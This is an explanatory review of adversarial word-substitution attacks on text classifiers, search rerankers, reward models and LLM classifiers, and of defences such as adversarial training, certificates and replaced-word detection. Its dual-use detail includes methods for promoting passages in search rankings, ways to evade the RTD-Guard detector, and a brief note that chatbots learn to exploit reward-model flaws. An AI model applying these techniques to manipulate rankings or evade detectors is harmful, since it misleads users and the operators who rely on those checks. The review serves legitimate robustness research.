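The words that a sentiment classifier relies on most are often the ones that carry the sentiment. An attack that ranks words by importance therefore targets "superb" before "acting", and a poor replacement for "superb" is far more likely to change which label is correct.

Testing candidates on the classifier makes this worse, because a good classifier should change its answer when the sentiment changes. Suppose an attack tests 1,000 replacements, and 50 of them change the text's correct label. If the classifier changes its answer for 90% of these, that produces 45 flips. If it also wrongly changes its answer for 5% of the 950 harmless replacements, that produces about 48 more. The classifier is therefore right in nearly half of the attack's apparent successes.

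Now suppose the ranking steers the attack towards sentiment words, so that 150 of the 1,000 replacements change the correct label. About 76% of the flipped predictions are then correct. A more robust classifier also raises this share, because it makes fewer mistakes on replacements that leave the correct label unchanged.

Hauser and colleagues' word counts are consistent with this. On Yelp, 73% of the words TextFooler replaced were relatively more frequent in reviews of the correct class, but only 45% of the new words were. On AG's News, the share fell from 67% to 25%. A word can be typical of a class without determining the label, though, so these counts don't show how many labels changed.

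Roth and colleagues describe an attack that never replaces sentiment or negation words. This protects the label but also rules out many of the words that affect the classifier most. None of these human studies compared ranked and random orders with the same candidates, so the effect of ranking on validity has not been measured. The source of the candidates seems to matter a great deal. In Dyrmishi and colleagues' results, TextFooler, which ranks words, did about as well as the two genetic attacks, and all three take their candidates from counter-fitted embeddings.

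### When only the label has to survive

Some attackers don't need to preserve the meaning. A company posting fake reviews needs readers to get a good impression, and doesn't care whether "moving" has become "gripping". By this standard, Hauser and colleagues' estimate of 4% is much too low for TextFooler, and the 86% to 92% from the labelling tests is more relevant. BAE and CLARE still do poorly by this standard, because their texts often didn't keep even the original label.

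Attackers also differ in how natural the text must look. Morris and colleagues give the example of people who download illegal copies of a document, who know that someone has altered it and don't mind as long as they can read it. A phishing email, by contrast, fails if its odd wording makes the reader suspicious, even if its label is unchanged. Dyrmishi and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers state which kind of system and attacker they mean.

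A word substitution can preserve a text's meaning but change its correct label. Morris and colleagues imagine a classifier that separates modern from early modern English. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" could change the correct label from modern to early modern.

In fact-checking, the label usually depends on the claim's exact meaning. *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (2024) gives an example in which "destroy" could be replaced with "save" or "knock". "Save" reads more naturally but reverses the claim. An attacker spreading a false claim gains nothing if the altered version is true.

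### Human evaluations from 2025 and 2026

*Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* reports that automatic scores can badly misjudge whether altered fact-checking claims keep their meaning. The attack fooled a specially trained RoBERTa fact-checking model on every text, with average scores of 0.84 out of 1 for similarity in meaning and 0.97 for similarity in spelling. But when people judged a sample taken almost entirely from these attacks, they found that 63% of the texts changed the original meaning, 30% were nonsense, and only 7% preserved the meaning.

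The sample came from a competition that Przybyła, Wu and colleagues (2024) describe in *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6*. At least two people judged each pair of texts, and a third judged it if they disagreed, according to CheckThat! Lab's *CLEF2024 InCrediblAE Manual Evaluation Dataset*. The BeamAttack paper attributes the changed meanings to the masked language model and much of the nonsense to the attack's option to delete words. The high spelling scores suggest that a small edit is often enough to ruin a factual claim.

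In 2026, Guo and colleagues asked ten volunteers to label texts from five hard-label attacks on BERT, using 50 texts per attack for each dataset. The table includes the average share of words each attack changed under the same query budget.

| Attack | Correct label, MR | Words changed, MR | Correct label, IMDB | Words changed, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLA | 62.8% | 27.2% | 64.4% | 19.9% |
| HQA-Attack | 65.2% | 16.2% | 88.3% | 14.0% |
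| TextHoaxer | 66.0% | 16.9% | 88.6% | 10.0% |
| LeapAttack | 67.5% | 17.0% | 86.9% | 10.9% |
| LBA | 70.4% | 12.4% | 90.6% | 3.9% |

LBA changed the fewest words, and its texts kept their original labels most often. But volunteers still labelled almost 30% of its altered film-review sentences differently from the originals, either because they misread them or because the sentiment had changed. Full IMDB reviews kept their labels more often, probably because they contain more unchanged evidence of the writer's opinion. Guo and colleagues don't report how accurately the volunteers labelled the unaltered texts, so some of these mismatches may have nothing to do with the attacks.

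They also used GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, as a judge. It gave the correct label to 91.5% of the original MR sentences and to 60.6–66.2% of the altered ones. This is weaker evidence than the human labels, because the same paper reports successful attacks on a version of GPT-4o for 71.7% of MR sentences. When the judge gives a different label, either the sentiment has changed or the attack has also worked on the judge.

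Readers may notice much less in a long document. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025) tests attacks on language models that review academic papers. People with experience of academic writing identified the papers altered by BERT-Attack with 50% accuracy, no better than chance. When asked to find the altered paragraph, they were right 8% of the time. This helps an attacker avoid suspicion, but an unnoticed change can still make a paper's claims false.

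## What do these attacks show about current models and defences?

The classic attacks still fool classifiers tested in 2025 and 2026, although they often fail when limited to 100 queries per text. Similar attacks work on large language models used as classifiers and on models that rank search results or score chatbot answers. Adversarial training helps most against the kind of attack used in training. No one has yet tested a leading detector of replaced words against an attacker who knows about it.

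### Fine-tuned classifiers

*SEP-Attack* tested older attacks with a limit of 100 queries per text. Against BERT, TextFooler succeeded on only 7.1% of IMDB reviews, compared with about 85% in its original test without a limit. On a review of average length, the attack runs out of queries before it finishes ranking the words.

SEP-Attack itself ranks and replaces words using four models of the attacker's own. It scores a text by how far the correct label $y$ leads the next most likely label $y'$, averaged over these models with weights $w_n$:

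$$\delta(x) = \sum_n w_n \big[\, p_n(y \mid x) - \max_{y' \ne y} p_n(y' \mid x) \,\big]$$

The attack ranks words by the effect of deleting them on this score. It then replaces more words than its limit allows and restores original words until the text is within the limit, which corrects some of the ranking's mistakes. It sends only the ten texts that seem most likely to fool the victim. The table shows success rates against BERT. "Transferred TextFooler" also prepares its texts on the attacker's own models.

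| Attack | Queries allowed | MR | AG's News | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 100 | 47.1% | 18.8% | 14.8% | 7.1% |
| HQA-Attack (label only) | 100 | 61.4% | 33.0% | 34.4% | 27.8% |
| Transferred TextFooler | 10 | 19.1% | 12.7% | 27.5% | 37.4% |
| SEP-Attack | 10 | 70.2% | 58.8% | 93.0% | 99.1% |

Limiting an attacker to a few queries therefore gives little protection if the attacker has similar models to practise on. SEP-Attack's own models were probably trained on the same datasets as the victim, which an outsider may not be able to do. But the attack also worked on commercial sentiment services. In a test on 100 Yelp reviews, with ten queries each, its success rate was 64.1% against Alibaba's service and 75.3% against Google's. The paper measures only success rates, so we don't know how many of the altered texts kept their meaning.

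Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026), in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, return to genetic search. Their attack, GAversary, needs the victim's scores. To change a word, it hides the word, finds replacements that fit up to four words of context on each side, and keeps the most damaging one. It doesn't rank the words, and it has no constraint on part of speech or similarity. The table compares it with two older attacks on BERT, which was 84.2% accurate on MR and 95.1% accurate on AG's News before the attacks.

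| Attack | Accuracy after, MR | Words changed, MR | Queries, MR | Accuracy after, AG's News | Words changed, AG's News | Queries, AG's News |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 36.5% | 13.7% | 63 | 81.6% | 7.3% | 123 |
| A2T | 59.8% | 12.0% | 18 | 82.9% | 7.7% | 27 |
| GAversary | 19.5% | 20.7% | 133 | 73.2% | 12.3% | 218 |

GAversary lowered accuracy the most but also changed the most words. Singh and colleagues call all three attacks black-box, although A2T ranks words by gradient. They didn't compare GAversary with TextFooler, which had lowered BERT's accuracy further on both datasets in 2019. Their results therefore don't show that evolutionary search is better than an attack that ranks words first.

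Some replacements change facts. A2T changed "Wednesday" to "Thursday" in a news item, and the attacks replaced Melbourne with other Australian cities. Such changes keep the topic of a news item but may make it false.

Very small tests can make a model look much safer than it is. *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (Gidatkar, Ajao and Shardlow, 2025) reports that BERT-Attack never succeeded against RoBERTa, but the test used only seven texts. An attack that succeeds 35% of the time would fail on all seven in about 5% of such tests. RoBERTa was also only 35% accurate before the attack. In the same study, BERT classified only 48 of 100 two-class sentences correctly before the attack, no better than guessing, so something was probably wrong with the setup. TextFooler then changed BERT's predictions for 45 of those 48.

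### Large language models used as classifiers

SEP-Attack also tested three language models that had been told to classify texts, again preparing its texts on smaller models.

| Victim | Accuracy before, AG's News | Attack success, AG's News | Accuracy before, Yelp | Attack success, Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 81.6% | 38.7% | 94.2% | 65.0% |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 75.0% | 41.6% | 93.6% | 72.9% |
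| GPT-3.5 | 82.4% | 32.3% | 95.0% | 64.4% |

These models were harder to fool than BERT, on which the same attack succeeded 58.8% and 93.0% of the time. The difference may come from their broader training, or from the attacker's own models resembling BERT more closely. Guo and colleagues also tested their label-only attack on Llama 2 and GPT-4o, and report that it outperformed earlier label-only attacks. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the tests don't cover the strongest models of late 2026.

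### Search systems and reward models

Word substitutions can also raise a text's score in a system that compares texts. Search systems often use a retriever, which turns queries and passages into vectors and finds the passages closest to the query, followed by a reranker, which reads the query together with each of the best candidates and sorts them again. A reward model scores a chatbot's answers, and developers use its scores to train the chatbot to answer better.

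*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* attacks all three kinds of model in the same way. It edits irrelevant passages until one ranks first, or edits answers that people rejected until one scores higher than the answer they preferred. One attack finds candidate swaps using HotFlip's gradient estimate, which requires white-box access. The other uses a masked language model to suggest swaps and needs only the victim model's scores. Both keep a beam of 16 texts and try 16 changes to each, for up to 512 rounds. That allows more than 130,000 scored texts per attack, far more than a commercial service would probably allow.

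The table shows the success rate and the average number of edits, with failed attacks counted as 512 edits.

| Victim | Gradient-guided swaps | Masked-model swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Retriever, based on BERT | 100%, 16 | 100%, 34 |
| Reranker, based on Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters | 97.9%, 62 | 93.8%, 88 |
| Reward model, based on Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters | 95.3%, 94 | 99.3%, 49 |

Gradients helped most against the retriever, where they halved the number of edits. Against the reward model, the masked-model attack succeeded more often and with fewer edits. Failed attacks explain only part of the difference in edits. Among successful attacks, the averages were about 73 edits with gradients and 45 without. An attacker may therefore lose little by not having gradients, as long as they can see scores and send many queries.

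The search does not prevent word swaps from making a passage relevant to the query or improving a rejected answer. In some of the attacks counted as successes, the model may therefore have scored the edited text correctly, especially after dozens of swaps.

Karmakar, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *One Word is Enough*, make a much smaller change to a passage. They average the embeddings of the query's words, find the word closest to that average, and insert it into the passage they want to promote. They choose the position with a loss that is large when other passages outscore the target:

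$$L = \sum_{d' \ne d} \max\big(0,\; \beta - f(q,d) + f(q,d')\big)$$

Here $f(q,d)$ is the reranker's score for passage $d$ and query $q$, and $\beta$ is the lead the target should have. The attack computes the squared length of this loss's gradient for every token in the passage. It then tries the new word at the 20 positions with the largest values and keeps the position that gives the highest score.

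The table shows how often each method improved a passage's rank, among the top 100 passages for each of 43 test queries from 2019. PRADA, an older attack that changes many words, was designed for black-box use, but Karmakar and colleagues gave it white-box access for this comparison.

| Method | Needs gradients | BERT reranker | monoT5 reranker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert the word at the start | no | 56.6% | 57.5% |
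| Replace the most similar word | no | 38.1% | 53.8% |
| Insert at the best of 20 positions | yes | 91.0% | 65.2% |
| PRADA | yes | 96.7% | 69.8% |

The gradient-guided insertion changed 1% to 1.5% of the tokens, compared with about 10% to 12% for PRADA. But part of its advantage over inserting at the start may come from trying 20 positions instead of one. Testing 20 random positions as a control would show how much the gradient contributes.

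"Success" here means any rise in rank. The best insertion moved passages up by 13 places on average with the BERT reranker, and passages ranked roughly 40th to 80th were the easiest to move. A passage that rises from 60th to 47th is still unlikely to reach a reader, but it may make the cutoff for the next stage.

Researchers have also applied gradient-guided token search to prompts for generative language models.

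### Which kind of access is realistic?

An attacker can't compute a model's gradients when the company offers only an interface to it. SEP-Attack calls white-box attacks impractical in most real settings but useful for internal testing.

Most services don't return scores, according to Guo and colleagues, but some do. SEP-Attack ran TextBugger, which needs scores, against both the Alibaba and Google services. For a typical service, though, hard-label and transfer attacks are more realistic tests. A search engine shows someone trying to promote a web page the order of results, but usually not the scores. They can insert a query word at the start of the page without knowing either.

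### Adversarial training

Defences can make the model less sensitive to replacements, prove that no allowed replacement changes its prediction, or look for replaced words in incoming texts. Adversarial training takes the first approach by adding altered texts with their original labels to the training data.

Yoo and Qi designed A2T to make this affordable. Their model first trains on the original texts for one pass through the data. Before each of three further passes, A2T attacks the current model until it has collected altered texts equal to 20% of the training set. The model then trains on both kinds of text to minimise

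$$L(\theta, x, y) + \alpha\, L(\theta, A(\theta, x, y), y)$$

where $A$ is the attack and $\alpha = 1$ gives both losses equal weight. A2T's gradient ranking helps make it fast enough to repeat. Collecting more than 20% didn't make the model more robust.

Yoo and Qi then ran A2T and four other attacks on BERT with and without this adversarial training. Each cell shows the attack's success rate without the training, then with it.

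| Attack | IMDB | MR | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2T | 42.9%, 12.7% | 20.9%, 13.2% | 25.4%, 11.5% | 53.3%, 15.6% |
| TextFooler | 85.0%, 66.0% | 91.6%, 90.6% | 55.9%, 57.9% | 97.5%, 92.2% |
| PWWS | 87.5%, 70.9% | 82.1%, 80.4% | 67.9%, 65.4% | 98.5%, 97.5% |
| BAE | 60.5%, 46.7% | 52.6%, 51.5% | 37.8%, 34.4% | 76.7%, 75.9% |
| Swarm | 43.8%, 16.5% | 81.6%, 73.2% | 40.3%, 26.4% | 92.1%, 89.1% |

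Training on A2T's adversarial examples worked well against A2T itself and helped against all the attacks on IMDB. On MR and SNLI, it made little difference against TextFooler, PWWS or BAE. Accuracy on unmodified text rose slightly on three datasets and fell by 0.1 points on SNLI.

These tests are fairly strong because the attacks could adapt to the trained model, and A2T could use its gradients. Only reusing old adversarial texts would have been misleading. The trained model correctly classified 94.0% of the IMDB texts that TextFooler had used to fool the ordinary model, but when TextFooler attacked the trained model directly, it still succeeded on 66.0% of reviews. A direct attack can search for mistakes other than the ones the old texts exploited.

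The quality of the altered texts used for training also matters. When Yoo and Qi took replacements from a masked language model instead of counter-fitted embeddings, BERT's ordinary accuracy on SNLI fell from 90.3% to 87.9%. They think the masked language model's replacements change the meaning more often, in which case BERT learns from wrongly labelled texts.

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* trains models with a penalty whenever an altered text $x'$ scores higher than the original $x$:

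$$\max\big(0,\; s(x') - s(x)\big)^2$$

Training on texts altered by HotFlip reduced the success rate of gradient-guided swaps against the reward model from 95.3% to 68.3%. Masked-model swaps still succeeded 97.0% of the time, though they needed 76 edits instead of 49. The training also did not protect rerankers against inserted sentences. An unrelated sentence raised a passage's score in 21.8% of tests, compared with 21.1% before training. Training on inserted sentences reduced this to 0.2%.

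Combining four kinds of training usually gave the best protection, but word swaps proposed by a masked language model still succeeded 97.0% of the time against the reward model. The paper reran every attack on the trained models with the full attack budget and gave HotFlip access to the models' gradients. It warns that testing with a smaller budget can make a model look robust when it isn't.

A more robust reward model can also improve the chatbot trained with it, because a chatbot may learn during training to exploit the reward model's flaws, producing answers that score well without being good. The paper trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters twice, first with an ordinary reward model and then, separately, with one that had received the combined training. Another language model preferred the second chatbot's answers in 46.3% of comparisons and the first's in 42.6%. This small but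 statistically significant gain comes from training against an adversary that adapts to the reward model.

Adversarial training protects less well against adversarial texts transferred from other models. After BERT was trained on HotFlip's altered texts, SEP-Attack's success rate against it fell from 58.8% to 33.3% on AG's News, but only from 99.1% to 85.4% on IMDB.

### What does a certificate guarantee?

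A certificate of robustness is a proof that no combination of allowed substitutions changes the classifier's answer for a particular text. If $S(x)$ is the search space around the text $x$ and $y$ is the correct label, it proves that

$$f(x') = y \quad \text{for every } x' \in S(x)$$

The attacker's ranking then makes no difference, because the proof covers the resulting text whatever order the words are replaced in. Knowing about the defence doesn't help the attacker either, unless they make a change outside $S(x)$. A synonym from a new list, an inserted word or a misspelling may be enough.

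Interval bound propagation is one way to prove that no allowed combination of substitutions can change a classifier's label. For each number in a word's embedding, it takes the lowest and highest values among the word and its allowed substitutes. It then uses these ranges to compute lower and upper bounds for every later number in the network. The proof succeeds if the lower bound on the correct class's score is above the upper bound on every other class's score. The bounds tend to grow wider than necessary, so the method can fail to certify a text that no attack could flip.

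Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, instead use limits on how fast the model's outputs can change. For each output $F_i$, $M_{ij}$ is an upper limit on its slope with respect to input number $j$, and $T_{ijk}$ is an upper limit on its curvature, or how fast that slope changes. If a substitution shifts the inputs by $\delta$, then

$$|F_i(x+\delta) - F_i(x)| \le \sum_j M_{ij}|\delta_j| + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{j,k} T_{ijk}|\delta_j||\delta_k|$$

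Training adds both sets of limits to the loss, so the model learns to keep its slopes and curvature small.

Suppose a model has one input number and scores the correct class 3.0 and the other class 0.5. A substitution can shift the input by up to 0.5, and both scores have a slope limit of 2 and a curvature limit of 4. The slope term allows each score to change by up to 1.0, so the correct class scores at least 2.0, the other scores at most 1.5, and the label cannot change. Adding the curvature term allows a further change of 0.5. The correct class is then only guaranteed to score at least 1.5, and the other could score up to 2.0, so the bounds no longer prove that the label is safe.

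The curvature term can't strengthen the guarantee here, because the slope limit already applies everywhere between the two inputs, which makes the first sum a valid bound by itself. A curvature limit would help if the first sum used the actual slope at the original text. If that slope were 0.5, the two terms would add up to 0.75, a tighter limit than 1.0. Penalising curvature during training may still produce a smoother model, but it doesn't tighten this proof.

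The paper reports 90.7% "certified robust accuracy" for a convolutional network on Yahoo! Answers, a dataset of questions in ten topics. This is the network's accuracy on 1,000 texts, all of which it had classified correctly before particle swarm search attacked them. The figure shows that this one attack usually failed. Neither it nor the paper's other main results are certificates, because they don't prove that every attack must fail.

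The reported gain of 23.4 points over the earlier slope-only method may also come from a difference in measurement. The new model's accuracy under attack is higher than its ordinary accuracy of 63.3%, which is possible only because the test leaves out texts the model misclassified without an attack. The older method scored 67.3% under attack and 72.8% without one. If the 67.3% covers all texts, about 92% of the older method's correct answers stayed correct under attack, slightly more than with the new method.

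The network's accuracy on unaltered text also fell, from 72.6% with standard training to 63.3%. Bouri and colleagues tested only convolutional networks and bidirectional LSTMs, using three query-based attacks and no gradient-based ones. For the LSTMs, they calculated the curvature limits only for the last step in each direction, so the limits don't cover the whole computation.

### Detecting the replaced words

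A detector leaves the classifier unchanged and checks each incoming text. *RTD-Guard* uses ELECTRA, a language model whose original training included finding words that another model had replaced, to estimate how likely each token is to be a replacement. It then masks the five tokens most likely to be replacements and measures how much the classifier's confidence in its original answer changes. It flags the text if the change is more than 0.3.

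In one example, an attack replaced "fraud squad chief" with "hoax battalion leiter", and the classifier changed the news item's label from "science or technology" to "world", with 54% confidence. After the detector masked the suspicious tokens, the classifier went back to "science or technology" with 96% confidence. Confidence in "world" therefore fell by at least 50 percentage points, which was enough for the detector to flag the text.

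The table shows the share of altered texts that the detector caught at a setting that wrongly flagged 10% of unaltered texts. "TextFooler, strict" uses the tighter constraints that Morris and colleagues developed from human judgements.

| Attack | AG's News | IMDB | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 97.5% | 98.5% | 99.1% |
| PWWS | 98.1% | 98.1% | 97.6% |
| BAE | 98.1% | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| TextFooler, strict | 100% | 96.3% | 100% |

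RTD-Guard usually did better than GradMask, a detector that masks the words with the largest gradients. Gradients can find altered words, as Guided Perturbation Sensitivity also found, but important words in unaltered texts have large gradients too. Masking several of those words can change a correct prediction and cause a false alarm. RTD-Guard uses ELECTRA to find words that don't fit their context, and masking these is less likely to remove the meaning of an unaltered text.

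A 10% false-alarm rate is too high for many services. If one text in 1,000 is an attack, the detector would flag about 100 unaltered texts for every altered one. A service could raise the threshold, but the detector would then miss more attacks.

The altered texts came from a ready-made collection of attacks on BERT, so none of the attacks was designed to avoid the detector. ELECTRA is public, and an attacker could use it to reject suspicious replacements before querying the victim. The attacker could also keep changing words after the label flips, so that masking five tokens no longer restores the correct answer. Either strategy would probably reduce the detection rate, but might also leave fewer usable texts. The strict version of TextFooler tests this only partly, because its constraints make the replacements more natural but weren't designed to fool ELECTRA.

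Evaluations of defences also tend to rely on older attacks. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025) tests its method with TextFooler, TextBugger and PWWS, all published by 2019, and explains that TextAttack has limited support for newer ones.
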